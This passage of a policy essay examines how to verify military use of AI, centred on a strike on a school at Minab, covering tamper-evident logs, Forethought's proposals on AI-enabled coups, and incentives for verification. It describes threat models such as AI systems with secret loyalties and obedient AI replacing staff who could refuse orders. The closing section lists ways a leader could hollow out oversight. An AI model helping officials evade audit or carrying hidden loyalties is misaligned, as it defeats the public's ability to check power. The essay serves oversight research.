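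Research teams have built prototypes of most of these parts, but nobody appears to have combined them in a military targeting system. The department could not have solved the problem by adding them after the strike, because a root sent to the court in June could only expose changes made to the log after that. An investigator with the right clearance could still read whatever records the platform kept and question the officers under oath. That would protect less well against altered records, but it needs no new technology.

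Even the full system would leave a lot unknown. If the result were "never mentioned", Claude might still have proposed the site on a computer without a recorder, or another AI system might have proposed it. An officer might also have copied a suggestion from one screen into a different system without its number. If Claude had proposed the site, investigators could rerun the saved request with up-to-date intelligence to see whether the answer changed. But they might never know whether the strike would have happened without Claude, because they could not rerun the officers' decisions.

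A signed approval also doesn't show how carefully the officer looked. If one person had approved all 1,000 targets during those 24 hours, they would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people would have had nearly half an hour per target. Officers may also have approved many of the targets before the war. Recording when an officer opened and signed each file would help distinguish these cases. People who could read the intelligence would still have to judge whether the strike was lawful.

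Simulated tests can't show what a Claude Gov model did in February either. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a target in 69 to 72 percent of simulated trials by the testing company Vals AI. This is good evidence that someone needs to check such a model's suggestions, but the trials used a commercial model in an artificial situation.

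Amodei's answer also shows that Anthropic's two limits covered little. If an officer approved the target, the strike broke neither limit, so even a perfect check of both would have found no violation.

### Why Forethought wants more oversight

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, makes a broader case for checking how governments use AI. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but AI that could do these people's jobs would remove that need. The report identifies three dangers: leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, and a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

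Most of this depends on AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and on governments giving it real power. Smaller abuses need less of both. For example, a leader can already use a model to search for damaging information about opponents in far more documents than a loyal staff could read.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from 2026, points out that human staff also act as a check. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. An AI system that always obeyed would not have refused. Forethought doubts that companies can fill this gap, partly because government contracts often require zero data retention. It makes four proposals for oversight in the United States:

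- Agencies would have to log their use of AI comprehensively, and the logs would count as federal records.
- Software would automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to a court like the one that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, or to a congressional committee.
- Whistleblowers in national security would have better protection, especially when they talk to Congress.
- The GAO would have more capacity to audit national security uses of AI.

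Logging matters most for a case like Minab, because the other three proposals work much better with a record. Making the logs federal records would give officials a legal reason not to delete entries, but it would not reveal events that the software never logged. Hourly commitments would make later changes to the logs detectable, and auditors could look for systems without a recorder.

The flags would also need to cover illegal orders that the AI obeys. Each flag could list just a category and a severity, as in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, and a court could then demand the full record.

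### The department's objections

The department's best argument is that an elected government should make military decisions, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic wrote in March that operational decisions are the military's job and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

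This is a good reason not to let a company approve individual operations, but it does not apply to a court or a congressional committee. Congress is elected too, and the Constitution gives both Congress and the courts a part in checking the president. The Minab system also would not give anyone a veto, because the committee would ask its questions after the strike.

Delay is a weaker objection to keeping records, since each entry in CORDE's log took only milliseconds. A broken recorder would be a more serious problem because it could hold back an answer that troops needed immediately. A commander would want a way to override the recorder, but officials could abuse it to avoid the log. The recorder could number its entries so that each override left a gap, which the department would have to explain.

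The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. A complete log would collect the military's targets and intelligence in one place, and an enemy who broke in could learn the plan for the whole war. The break-ins at NEAR AI and Phala in November show that the risk is real. Splitting the decryption key between the department and a court would reduce it, as would keeping the log on an isolated network, but no safeguard would remove it. Judges are also reluctant to interfere in wartime. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active conflict.

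### When a government gains from being verifiable

The department's willingness to accept verification depends on what it expects the records to show. It would benefit from being able to prove that Claude had nothing to do with Minab, if that is the case. But if Claude chose the school and an officer approved the target without checking it, the department would probably prefer to have no proof.

Suppose a fraction p of disputed strikes would turn out badly for the department if somebody checked them. A good result is worth B to the department, a bad one costs it C, and each check costs L, including the risk of leaks. Agreeing to the checks in advance pays off if

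(1 − p)B > pC + L.

If L is negligible and 5 percent of the results would be bad, the department gains as long as the harm from a bad result is less than 19 times the benefit of a good one. If 30 percent would be bad, the limit falls to about 2.3 times. A government that runs its operations carefully therefore has more reason to agree to checks. But once officials know that a particular strike went wrong, p is 1 for that strike and they gain nothing from a check. The overseer therefore needs an agreement in advance, much as courts in the surveillance-order scheme post commitments before anyone disputes an order.

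In many settings, refusing to be checked would look like an admission of guilt. But outsiders can't infer much from a government agency's refusal, because even an innocent agency has secrets to protect. To get a government to accept verification, somebody therefore has to penalize refusal or reward acceptance.

Reciprocity can give both political parties and states a reason to accept verification. A party in government may accept records of its own AI use so that its opponents have to keep the same records when they take power. Forethought similarly argues that leaders who don't know who will control the most powerful AI have good reason to want protection against its misuse. This argument is weaker for a leader who already controls it and does not plan to leave office. Rival states could each accept inspection in return for inspecting the other, as in the proposals for nuclear warheads.

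Allies have more direct influence. A country that provides air bases or intelligence for a strike may have to answer to its own courts and voters if the strike kills children. It could make further cooperation depend on verifiable records, and the United States would find that condition harder to dismiss than a company's request.

Legal defence is also a reason for individual officers to support verification. A signed record would help an officer who had checked a target properly, especially if superiors later tried to blame the officer or the software. The armed forces would probably be divided over verification, though, because the same record would harm officers who approved targets without reading the files.

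Market access gives companies a much stronger reason to accept verification than it gives governments. An AI company could win cautious customers by proving how it handles their data, but here the department is the customer, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers to choose from. The department may still lose some goodwill. According to the court docket, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

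Congress has the strongest means of making the department accept verification. Forethought notes that Congress has to pass a defence bill every year, which gives members a regular chance to add conditions. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for wider safeguards in the fiscal 2027 bill. A rule about human authority would be much easier to enforce if the law also required a record of what the human saw and when they gave approval.

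Forethought accepts that such rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that this is a real drawback because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. That is a reason to start with records that add milliseconds rather than approvals that add hours.

### How to hollow out a scheme

Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, though it thinks some would be difficult to remove alone. A leader need not abolish a verification scheme or break its cryptography to make it useless. There are quieter ways:

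- Narrow the claim. A government could prove that a human approved every target while its officers spent a few seconds on each. It could promise not to track Americans "deliberately" and call everything else incidental. Overseers can test a proposed claim against past scandals. If the claim would have been true throughout a known abuse, it is too narrow.

- Use a system that nobody monitors. OpenAI's agreement excludes the National Security Agency (NSA), but the California court cites news reports from around April that the NSA had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model. A limit in one supplier's contract does not apply when the work moves to another supplier's model. A law could attach the duty to keep records to the activity, such as choosing targets, whichever model an agency uses.

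- Control the keys or the suppliers. An official who holds every signing key can create approvals that no officer gave. A department that chooses its own suppliers can replace any company that insists on a recorder. Dividing the keys between branches of government would make the first harder, and imposing the same duty on every supplier would make the second pointless.

- Put pressure on the intermediary. A government can cut an inspector's budget or withdraw a security clearance. It can also threaten a company's other business. Anthropic told the appeals court that its designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Inspectors need fixed terms, protected funding and the right to report directly to a court. A company in Anthropic's position is a poor choice of inspector, because its customer can punish it.

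- Change the rule. If officials redefine surveillance or lower the standard for human control, every later proof can be valid and mean less. Forethought notes that the US rules on autonomous weapons rest on a department directive, which the government could rescind at any time. Each proof should therefore name the exact version of the rule it applies, and the overseer should receive every new version before it takes effect. Putting the basic limits in a statute would force the government to seek the consent of Congress before loosening them.
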